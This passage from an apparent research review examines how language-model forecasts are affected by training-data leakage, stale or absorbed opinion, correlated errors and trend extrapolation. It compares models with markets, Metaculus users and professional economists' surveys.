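r = φF + ηL + δ(F × L) + error.

A positive δ means the headline forecasts are more accurate on days the model seems to remember, which is the sign of leakage.

The model showed strong recall of a jump in Kodak's share price. On July 28, 2020, the photography company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded roughly 318% higher. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, the model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up". If the model were then shown the headline and answered "good", a test that counted this as a successful forecast might be measuring its memory.

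Across the whole sample, δ was 0.162 and statistically significant. Each step up in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.141 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.303 points higher when L was 1. In 2024, after the cutoff, L fell almost to zero for every company and δ was no longer significant. The 2024 result is weak evidence, because L varied so little that the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

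*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) asks how much of the apparent predictability comes from contamination. The test is designed to detect leakage, not measure its size, but the coefficients allow a rough estimate. If all of δ comes from memory, the average L of 0.414 implies that recall accounts for about 0.067 of the average effect of 0.208, or about a third.

The stronger forecasts on memorable days may not come entirely from memory. Memorable days are often days of large price moves, and average L peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. If good news moves prices more on such days, the forecasts would look stronger even for a model with no memory. Gao and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that recall is independent of the return that the news would justify. Their data also show that reading headlines helps, because the model's forecasts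 still predicted returns in 2024, when it could not have known the outcomes, and the effect was larger than before the cutoff.

Leakage was smaller in a second application, where the model used transcripts of calls between executives and investors to forecast company investment two quarters ahead. A rise of one standard deviation in L strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12%, compared with 32% for headlines. The model had far less to remember in the transcripts, where L averaged 0.028.

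Memory of economic statistics is less precise than the Kodak case suggests. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall of past economic figures without search. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for quarterly economic growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. Its answers followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

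The model also mixed up different versions of the same number. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and then revise it, sometimes years later. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first estimate, the model's answers best fit a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2010 would therefore start from data that nobody had then.

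Publication dates were another source of error. Crane and colleagues told the model to imagine it was 5 p.m. on a given day in 2014 or early 2015 and asked which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series named a month whose figures the government had not yet released.

When Crane and colleagues told the model to forecast using only information from before a given date, its errors were just slightly larger than when it could use everything it remembered. Those errors were similar to professional economists' and often somewhat smaller. The researchers do not take this as proof of either skill or leakage, since a good forecaster should sometimes beat the economists. They suggest that the model remembers enough to contaminate its forecasts but not enough to make them perfect. A believable error rate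 in a backtest therefore doesn't guarantee that the model was really forecasting.

### Replaying markets against a frozen archive

Researchers can keep search from revealing outcomes by saving the evidence before the event. In *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), models forecast Polymarket questions that have already resolved, using a fixed copy of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the researchers choose a past cutoff time, and the database returns only what people wrote before it. Because the saved posts never change, they cannot contain news added later, as web pages can.

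A frozen archive can't stop a model from using outcomes it learned in training. Ye and colleagues therefore used nine freely available models, all older than the questions, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model forecast 216 markets twice, once from the question alone and once after searching the archive. Half of the markets had resolved to yes, and the forecasts were typically dated about three weeks before the market closed.

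The archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The largest Qwen3 model improved from 0.234 to 0.179, the best score in the test. The smaller models still scored poorly, and three did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The archive helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail. It made forecasts about entertainment worse. Most of those questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that correctly. With the archive, they treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence and changed correct answers to wrong ones.

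The gains probably overstate what searching would achieve in real use. Ye and colleagues kept a market only if a Qwen3 model judged that the archive strongly supported the actual outcome, and that same model got the best score. A real forecaster can't know in advance which questions have evidence that points to the right answer. The archive excludes later posts, but the choice of questions still depended on the outcomes.

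Replaying a market also lets researchers compare a model's forecast with the price at the same moment, when traders had no later information either. Ye and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's probability and the price, but report no results for this measure. Distance alone would not show which was closer to the truth. Their experiment therefore does not show whether any of the models matched the traders or had information that the price did not reflect.

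### Models trained only on old text

The most thorough way to prevent a model from remembering an outcome is to train it only on text written before the outcome occurred. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several earlier efforts. ChronoGPT, built for financial forecasting, is a series of models with a cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

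Modern information is hard to keep out of a model even when it is trained on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by modern editors from the scanned books. Teaching the model to answer questions could also have introduced modern information, because developers usually do this with examples written by people or by current models. Luo and colleagues instead built the example answers from passages in the old books, using only words from the passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

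One test for leaks of later text into the training data measured the probabilities that language models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM and similar models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, whereas a modern model's probabilities changed little over time. This suggests that the older-cutoff models' training data contains little text from after their cutoffs. It also gives no sign that these models could predict much of what followed, although new names and vocabulary would lower the probability of a description even if the event was foreseeable.

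The clearest apparent success comes from Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1930, which correctly names the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues count this as a leak, meaning that text from after 1930 got into the training data. A lucky guess is also conceivable, because Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, and one right answer isn't enough to tell a guess from a leak.

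These models are also weak by current standards. On a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right, while a smaller modern model got 77%. If TypewriterLM failed to anticipate an event, the reason might be limited ability rather than a lack of clues in the text.

Even a model trained on nothing written after its cutoff date would contain the consensus of its time. TypewriterLM can't have read that war broke out in 1914, but its training text includes parliamentary debates and a vast number of books by people who had opinions about the great powers. Whether it gave war a high or a low chance, it might be repeating some of those opinions. Most of its text dates from the nineteenth century, so some of them would have been decades old by 1913. To tell whether the model showed foresight, researchers would have to compare its forecasts with what informed people expected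 at the time, just as they compare a modern model's forecasts with market prices. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed the more demanding test of whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

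## Expert and media opinion absorbed in training

A model can learn a forecast from its training text the same way it learns a fact. Training raises the probability the model gives to the words that come next in the text. If thousands of articles from one spring follow "analysts expect the central bank to" with "cut rates in September", the model learns to give those words a high probability, much as it does "Paris" after "the capital of France is". The training text also contains base rates, meaning how often something has happened in the past, and received views that nobody puts a number on, such as a belief that ceasefires in a certain region never last.

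Only some of what a model absorbs in training is opinion. It also learns base rates, which are facts about the past, and applying them to new cases is a basic forecasting skill. An analyst's prediction, by contrast, is a conclusion that someone else has already drawn. A closed-book forecast can rest on both, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much it relies on each.

Whatever mix of expert and media opinion a model absorbs may be even older than its knowledge cutoff suggests, because people keep writing about a period for years after it ends. In the historical models that Luo and colleagues tested, the likelihood assigned to events began to fall shortly before each model's cutoff.

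If a model's forecasts come mainly from absorbed opinion, they should be closer to the consensus at its training cutoff than to the consensus on the day the question is asked. Models from different companies should make the same errors, because they trained on many of the same web pages. Their forecasts should also fail when a long trend breaks, because most people writing before the break expected the trend to continue. All of these signs can have other causes, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

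### What stale knowledge is worth

In a live test, Alur and colleagues drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open markets on each of seven nights and hid the prices from their system. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system with search scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111 (lower is better). The closed-book forecasts scored 0.3609, worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

A forecaster can score that badly and still be right more often than wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer scores 0.36 if 44% of the answers are wrong. The system's usual last step, Platt scaling, makes forecasts more extreme, so it would have increased the penalty for wrong answers.

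The gap between forecasts made with and without search is too wide to attribute to luck, even with only 64 questions. It is less certain that the closed-book forecasts were worse than a constant 50%. For the forecaster who is always 90% sure, chance would typically move the average score over 64 questions by about 0.05, and by more if several markets depended on the same news.

Markets that close within days are also an unusual sample. Some have a deadline that week, and others close early because the event has just happened, so the answer often depends on very recent news that a model without search can't have. On ForecastBench's market questions from 2024, with prices hidden, the same team's forecasts without search scored 0.116, and search improved this only to 0.085. If the system ran on OpenAI's o3, its knowledge cutoff was less than two months before those questions and more than fourteen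 months before the live test.

Larger samples suggest that absorbed knowledge helps a little in forecasting later events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no search or background. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved to yes, would have scored about 0.216. Three of the four models have listed cutoffs later than June 30, so their training data may have contained some of the outcomes. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score of all.

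Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got a much worse result from 94 questions on Manifold that resolved after the cutoffs of all 15 models tested. The average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313 and, on the whole, was no higher for events that happened than for those that didn't. The average of the ten large commercial models scored 0.312, so including small models doesn't explain the poor result. The questions were probably harder. Douven kept only those with at least 75 traders, which are more likely to be contested, and the outcomes split almost evenly between yes and no.

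Giving a model recent news can simply replace the older media opinion it absorbed in training with newer media opinion. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a 2025 study, found that adding recent news made some forecasts worse, for instance when a model relied too heavily on a rumour.

### Old opinion or thin knowledge

Poor scores on recent questions show that a model's knowledge is out of date, but not that it consists of opinion. A more direct test would compare each closed-book forecast with the market's price at the model's training cutoff and its price on the question date, to see which is closer.

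Another part of Douven's study comes closest to this, though it compares accuracy instead of distance. For 208 Manifold questions, Douven compared each model's forecasts with the market prices on that model's cutoff date. Every model was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. If a market had no trades by the cutoff, as was true of about a quarter of them for the oldest models, Douven used its opening price, which could reflect later news. Without those markets, the models' scores were still 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

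A model that had fully absorbed the traders' view at its cutoff would have matched their accuracy. These models were less accurate, so they clearly had not fully absorbed it. They may have absorbed a less accurate opinion, such as the newspapers', or a mix of views from several years, or very little about the question.

Distance from the current market price can't distinguish these possibilities either. Alur and colleagues also compared forecasts on 1,750 open markets with that day's prices. The average squared gap was 0.0910 without search and 0.0522 with it, or typical gaps of about 30 and 23 percentage points. Either relying on last year's consensus or guessing would put a model's forecasts further from today's price.

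Even where experts publish their numbers, AI forecasts can resemble them only loosely. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, a 2026 study of company earnings, found that model forecasts were on average close to the middle of the analysts' forecasts but fell within the analysts' range only 41% of the time.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) provides better evidence that closed-book forecasts rely on remembered precedents. The researchers tested how well four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, recalled 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. An answer scored 1 if the outcome and supporting details were right, 0.5 if the outcome was right but some details were wrong, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. The researchers then had the models forecast other markets. For each market, they found the ten questions from the recall test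 with the most similar wording and averaged the model's scores on them.

On open markets, forecasts were closer to the current price when a model remembered similar cases better. When it remembered all ten similar cases, its forecasts were about 4 percentage points closer to the price than when it remembered none. On resolved markets, forecasts were less accurate when the model remembered wrong outcomes for the similar cases. False memories were associated with about three times as much extra error as missing memories.

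For the resolved markets, Bhaskara and colleagues compared different models on the same question, so the topic's difficulty can't explain the pattern. But a model that had read more about a topic might both remember it better and forecast it better, without one causing the other. Remembered outcomes are also facts rather than opinions, and the study doesn't test whether the models were also repeating people's predictions.

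### Errors that models share

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Statisticians often estimate the number of independent forecasters equivalent to a correlated group as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* concludes that they work as a single oracle with some noise.

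But a high correlation is almost inevitable when outcomes can only be 0 or 1. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, f − o, and both forecasters subtract the same outcome. Suppose that two people draw their probabilities from separate hats, so that their forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the events. Their errors will still have a correlation of

Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(f)).

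If half of the events happen, Var(o) is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, Var(f) is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.86, which is higher than the 0.77 for the three models. The paper contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes this range from earlier research. Correlations between individual Metaculus users on the same 568 questions would have been a fairer comparison.

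The models are old by current standards, and they had probably seen the outcomes of some questions in training, so those questions didn't test forecasting. The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and the paper flags 27% of them as probably leaked because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. The correlation is 0.78 without the flagged questions, but this method would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had memorized.

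The same paper has what looks like direct evidence that models absorb opinion in training. It sorts questions into five categories and compares the models' average error in each with that of Metaculus users on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A positive error means the forecasts were too high.

| Category | Questions before ChatGPT | Models' average error | Metaculus users' average error |
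|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The correlation between the two columns of errors is 0.87, which the paper presents as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five categories, the result falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053). Without the 16 technology questions, the correlation across the other four categories drops to 0.55. People and models were also again forecasting many of the same events. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both groups would seem too optimistic about technology by a similar amount, even if neither had learned from the other. On the roughly 60 questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was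 −0.28.

Newer measurements have the same weakness. Li, Li and Cong measured the correlation between the squared errors of six models. It averaged 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those from mid-2025 onwards. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li, Li and Cong attribute the rise to hedging, since models tend to give similar, cautious probabilities for events that are not in their training data. Two forecasters who both answer 30% to every question have perfectly correlated squared errors, even if they have read entirely different sources.

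*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, which avoids much of this problem. But that measure doesn't work for yes-or-no forecasts, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

If models had absorbed the crowd's opinion, their errors should resemble the crowd's as well as one another's. *TimeSeek*, a 2026 study of forecasting agents, found only a modest correlation between the size of an agent's errors and the size of the market's, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 depending on the model.

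Models have more in common than the text they learned from, since developers also adjust most of them to people's preferences. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this preference training. It measured how often separate runs of the same version made mistakes on the same questions. The training raised the correlation between their errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

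This may mean only that preference training makes a model's answers less random, so it repeats its own mistakes more consistently. The correlation between small models from four different developers was 0.40. The questions also came from a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions, and were not about the future.

Models' errors differ enough to make combining their forecasts useful. Douven fitted a regression that combined the 15 models' forecasts, and it tended to give the most weight to models whose errors were least like the others', largely regardless of their accuracy. On the 94 later questions it scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average, which is a large improvement but still hardly better than answering 50% every time.

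### When a trend breaks

An AI agent relied too much on precedent when it forecast turnout for New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, gave a 25% chance that voters would cast at least 1.3 million ballots, a number no mayoral general election had reached since 2001. Voters cast 2.2 million, according to *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems. The earlier races had been uncompetitive, while turnout in the 2025 primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

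In another of the company's examples, the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. The agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between October 15 and the end of the year, but none came. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul, timed for a mid-October deadline. The agent found this in its research and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed the possibility because a pause would contradict "established patterns".

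In the last example, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days. The agent gave an 85% chance that the fall would reach 8% by the end of the year. Six days later the governing party did well in midterm elections, as polls had suggested, and the peso rose about 10% the next day. It ended the period down about 5%.

FutureSearch found these cases by looking through failed forecasts. The post's author has seen this mistake more often than the opposite one but gives no count, so the cases don't show how common it is. They are also poor evidence that the agent repeated opinions absorbed in training. The peso's fall began in October 2025, after the model's listed cutoff of August, so the agent can't have learned of that trend in training. According to the post, the standard view of emerging markets was that a good election result would strengthen the currency. An agent that repeated this view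 would have given a lower probability and been more accurate.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, separated extrapolation from opinion by giving models numbers that nobody had written about. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 steps of the growth phase as an unlabeled list of numbers and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead.

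Each forecast consisted of five values, which the model expected the outcome to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. To score them, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Unlike the score on a single yes-or-no question, this score penalises a forecast more the further its high values overshoot the actual outcome.

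More capable models forecast less accurately, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general ability and accuracy across 27 models. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a break in the trend alone was not enough to cause the problem. The more capable models were better at detecting the exponential curve and projected it further. Their 90th-percentile forecasts rose with the curve while their 10th-percentile forecasts stayed low, so after the drop the high forecasts were far above the outcome.

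Ability here means a score on general benchmarks, not model size. To test the effect of size, Merrill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both the larger size and the extra training made the forecasts worse. The extra training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

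The pattern also appeared in unlabelled real data, including COVID-19 cases, American house prices up to 2005 and episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers had picked these because the trend was known to break. They did not select for such breaks in 1,339 American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Forecasts of influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

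A simulated epidemic has no press coverage, so a model that forecasts it badly can only be extrapolating. A forecast that fails when a trend breaks is therefore weak evidence that the model absorbed a consensus. Opinion learned in training may even improve such forecasts, and Merrill and colleagues tested this by telling the models what the numbers represented.

The label made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. The models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks, and Opus 4.6 wrote of Brazil in the 1980s that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)". It still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high, so repeating the textbook view would have been far more accurate.

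For COVID-19, naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The more capable models may have used general knowledge of how epidemics end or actual case numbers they had memorized. For measles, the label weakened the correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. This change is harder to explain by memorization, because the label described the data only as tracking a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, state or year.

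## Comparisons with economists, opinion polls and pundits

If a model repeats the published views of economists, pollsters or pundits, it should make the same mistakes and be about as accurate. If it is more accurate, either it has information that they lacked or its training data included the outcome. Researchers can check this far better for economists than for pollsters or pundits, because economists have answered the same numerical questions about specific dates for decades.

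### The surveys of professional forecasters

Every quarter, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks around 40 economists to predict growth, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other figures. Researchers usually treat the median answer as the profession's consensus. An early comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024), found that Google's PaLM model had smaller squared errors on inflation than the survey in most years from 2019 to 2023. But these were backtests on years that PaLM's training data covered.

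In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) imitated the whole panel. They looked up its members' education, employers and careers and had GPT-4o mini play each member in every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt also contained the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the researchers also tested it on the four quarters of 2024. The table gives the average error of the median forecast in percentage points.

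| Forecast | AI, 1999–2023 | Economists, 1999–2023 | AI, 2024 | Economists, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, current quarter | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Unemployment, next quarter | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 1.84 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 2.36 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Treasury bill rate, current quarter | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
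| Treasury bill rate, next quarter | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Before the cutoff, the AI panel was more accurate than the economists in three of these six comparisons. It was also slightly more accurate on all three measures a year out, with an error of 0.91 for unemployment against the economists' 0.94. In 2024 the economists were more accurate in all six, although four quarters are too few to rule out chance. Some of the other results for 2024 are unusable because the correct figures were probably in the prompt. For eight of the 22 economic series, the AI panel's error for the current quarter was 0.00, and nobody can forecast a country's consumer spending to within a few million dollars.

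Hansen and colleagues argue that the model forecast the earlier years rather than remembering them. When they asked it to recall past figures, its errors were about 17 times as large, on average, as when it forecast the current quarter. But series measured in dollars, such as federal spending, dominate that average. The ratio was 1.03 for unemployment, 1.09 for inflation and 0.91 for the Treasury bill rate, so the model could recall these figures about as well as it forecast them.

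Another of their tests supports this. When the prompt gave the date but no economic data, the model's error on current unemployment rose by just 12%, to about 0.35. That was still lower than the error of the economists, who knew the latest figures. The model must have been drawing on what it remembered of the period, which may have included information from after the survey date.

The two panels disagreed most clearly in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero. The economists kept predicting that rates would rise within a year. Until the Fed started raising rates in 2015, the AI panel predicted that they would stay near zero. The model was right and did not repeat the consensus, but hindsight or a simple assumption that rates would not change would have produced the same forecasts.

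### How much comes from the economists' own forecasts

The previous quarter's medians, which were included in the prompt, are a consensus a few months old. Hansen and colleagues measured the medians' contribution by removing parts of the prompt. When they removed the personal details and the economic data but kept the medians, the error on real GDP a year ahead was 8% larger than with the full prompt. When they removed the medians too, that error was 53% larger than with the full prompt, and the error for the current quarter was more than seven times as large. They conclude that the model extracts knowledge from the economists' past forecasts while avoiding some of their biases.

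The GDP result overstates how much the model learned from the economists. GDP in the survey is measured in billions of dollars, and a model with no figures in its prompt has no level to start from. Inflation and unemployment are percentages that stay within a narrow range, and the model's errors on them were only about 10% larger without any data.

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports a similar test on the European Central Bank's survey. GPT-4o answered 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025 as 2,368 different economic specialists, using descriptions from a public collection of invented characters. The prompt included recent economic data and the central bank's latest press release. It apparently also included the survey's past medians, since the paper proposes removing them in future work.

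The AI median was about as accurate as the human one. In seven of 16 comparisons from before 2024, the two had the same average error to two decimal places. Results were mixed in the six rounds after the cutoff. For unemployment in the current year, the AI's error was 0.05 percentage points and the economists' was 0.15. For inflation, the AI's error was 0.10 points and the economists' was 0.01.

This is better evidence than the American test that a model can forecast about as accurately as economists after its cutoff, but it isn't evidence that the model adds information the economists lack. A forecaster who resubmitted the previous round's median would also be about as accurate as the panel when the economy is stable. Neither study reports how accurate that approach would have been, or tests whether combining the AI forecast with the survey improves on the survey alone.

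### Inflation forecasts made live

A model without the economists' forecasts or recent data does much worse. In *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo forecast US inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 without internet access. For comparison, the researchers also asked it in 2025 to forecast each month from January 2019 to April 2024 as if that month were the present. They judged its current-month forecasts against the Cleveland Fed's, which come from a statistical model that the bank updates daily.

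For months before April 2023, which Alam and colleagues treat as the knowledge cutoff, the mean squared error of GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. The ratio was 12.8 for the following year and 7.3 in the live test. The live forecasts also got the direction of change in inflation wrong in 54% of months, which is worse than chance. Forecasts for the coming year hardly changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation changed.

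One backtested forecast suggests that the earlier figures looked so good because the model's training data included the outcomes. Asked to imagine that it was May 2021 and to predict inflation a year later, the model answered 8.6% in about one run in six, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

The live test measures how well a model forecasts inflation from outdated knowledge, not how well it can do so with current news. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but were not reliably more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was already old when they published, and a newer model would probably use the search results better.

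### A panel that agrees with itself

A central bank can use the spread of economists' forecasts to judge how uncertain the outlook is. The European AI panel had almost no spread. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points among the 2,368 characters, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. Removing the character descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. The panel therefore gave no more protection against error than a single forecaster would.

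Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, got more varied answers from a model by giving it people's own past answers. They asked GPT-5.4 to play individual chief financial officers and predict their ratings of optimism about the US economy, from 0 to 100, in 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025. For executives who had never answered before, the spread of the model's predictions was 26% of the spread of the human ratings. When the prompt included an executive's earlier ratings, it was 90%.

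The individual ratings were never public, so the model could not have memorised them. Its predictions helped to explain an executive's rating after Graham and colleagues accounted for the previous rating, so it did more than repeat the last answer. But they tested whether a model can predict what executives believe, not whether those beliefs, or the model's, were correct.

The largest comparison with expert economists has a similar limit. A long-running poll asks leading academics in the United States and Europe whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, monetary policy and other topics. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most of the statements are not forecasts that can be checked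 against a later outcome, and the economists' most common answer can be wrong.

The models matched the economists' most common answer between 45% of the time (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash). The economists matched it 52% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models were closer to the consensus than a typical panel member was. The models were also blander, choosing "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13% for the economists.

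Matches were rarer for statements from after 2019, mainly because the economists were more divided. Once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists, the effect of the year shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This is partly arithmetic, since the most common answer is hard to match when the votes are evenly split.

Gürdal and Torul tested whether models had learned the experts' answers in training by comparing statements from just before and just after the cutoffs of two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers moved 0.21 points further from the economists' most common answer at its cutoff (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's did not move significantly. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise is "often an illusion sustained by training-data density", but one significant result out of two is weak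 support for such a broad claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro's jump does suggest that it had absorbed the experts' opinions, because its training data would have included the panel's votes and the surrounding debate only for the earlier statements.

### Inherited mistakes

A model that simply remembered outcomes would not make a group's mistakes. The best-known mistake in the survey of professional forecasters is under-reaction. If news justifies raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, the consensus might move only to 2.5% and catch up later. Economists detect this by checking whether revisions predict errors:

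outcome − forecast = α + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error.

A positive β means that when forecasters raised their forecast, they should have raised it more.

The economist Leland Bybee gave a language model *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021 and asked it to predict how the economy and financial markets would do. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023), the answers closely matched several surveys, including one of professional forecasters, and under-reacted in the same way. With perfect recall of later events, the model would not have under-reacted, so hindsight can't fully explain these answers. However, the model may have picked up the economists' views from the articles in its prompt rather than from its training.

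The match isn't complete. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, repeated the exercise with a small Google model and got broadly similar results for 13 of 14 economic variables. The exception was the three-month Treasury bill rate. During the 2008 crisis the professionals predicted a fall, but the model predicted a rise, with the explanation that investors were rushing into safe assets. Such a rush normally pushes the rate down, and the explanation also left out the Fed's rate cuts, so the model's departure from the consensus was an error rather than foresight. When the researchers strengthened the part of the model's internal activity most associated with central-bank bond buying, the model predicted a fall.

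Investors tend to make the opposite mistake to under-reaction. They expect shares that have just risen to keep rising, although over periods of a few weeks share prices tend to reverse. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, looked for this habit in GPT-4o using 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the following week. The model got the previous 12 weekly returns for each share, without the company's name, and produced its own ranking. The researchers then estimated how much weight each past week carried:

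predicted rank = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₁₂r₁₂ + error,

where r₁ is last week's return, r₂ the return of the week before, and so on, and a higher rank score means a better expected return. For both people and GPT-4o, the weights on recent weeks were positive and largest for the latest ones. Because real returns tended to reverse, shares that the model ranked highly went on to do worse.

The correlation between the model's rankings and the people's average rankings was a modest 0.28, but the people knew which companies they were ranking and could follow the news. GPT-4o also extrapolated when it forecast the whole American stock market, and its forecasts correlated at 0.74 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Instructions to avoid behavioural biases didn't eliminate the extrapolation. Having the model reflect on a well-known paper about investors' extrapolation and rewrite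 its own prompt worked best, reducing the effect by about 30%.

It is less clear that the models extrapolate because people do. GPT-4o extrapolated just as much when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in cash flow, and it extrapolated even from simulated returns that tended to reverse. This looks more like a general tendency to continue patterns, which also appeared when Merrill and colleagues gave models unlabelled epidemic data. GPT-4o also gave more weight to recent gains, whereas people gave more weight to losses.

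The model never saw the companies' names, so this is not an opinion about particular companies that it picked up and repeated. The under-reaction in Bybee's study may not be inherited either, because any cautious forecaster who adjusts slowly will under-react.

### Elections and polls

Researchers use language models to study elections in two ways that are easily confused. The first is to simulate voters. Researchers give the model a profile, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican, and ask it to answer as that person. Repeating this for thousands of profiles produces an artificial poll. The second is to forecast the result by asking the model for the probability that a candidate will win, as on a prediction market.

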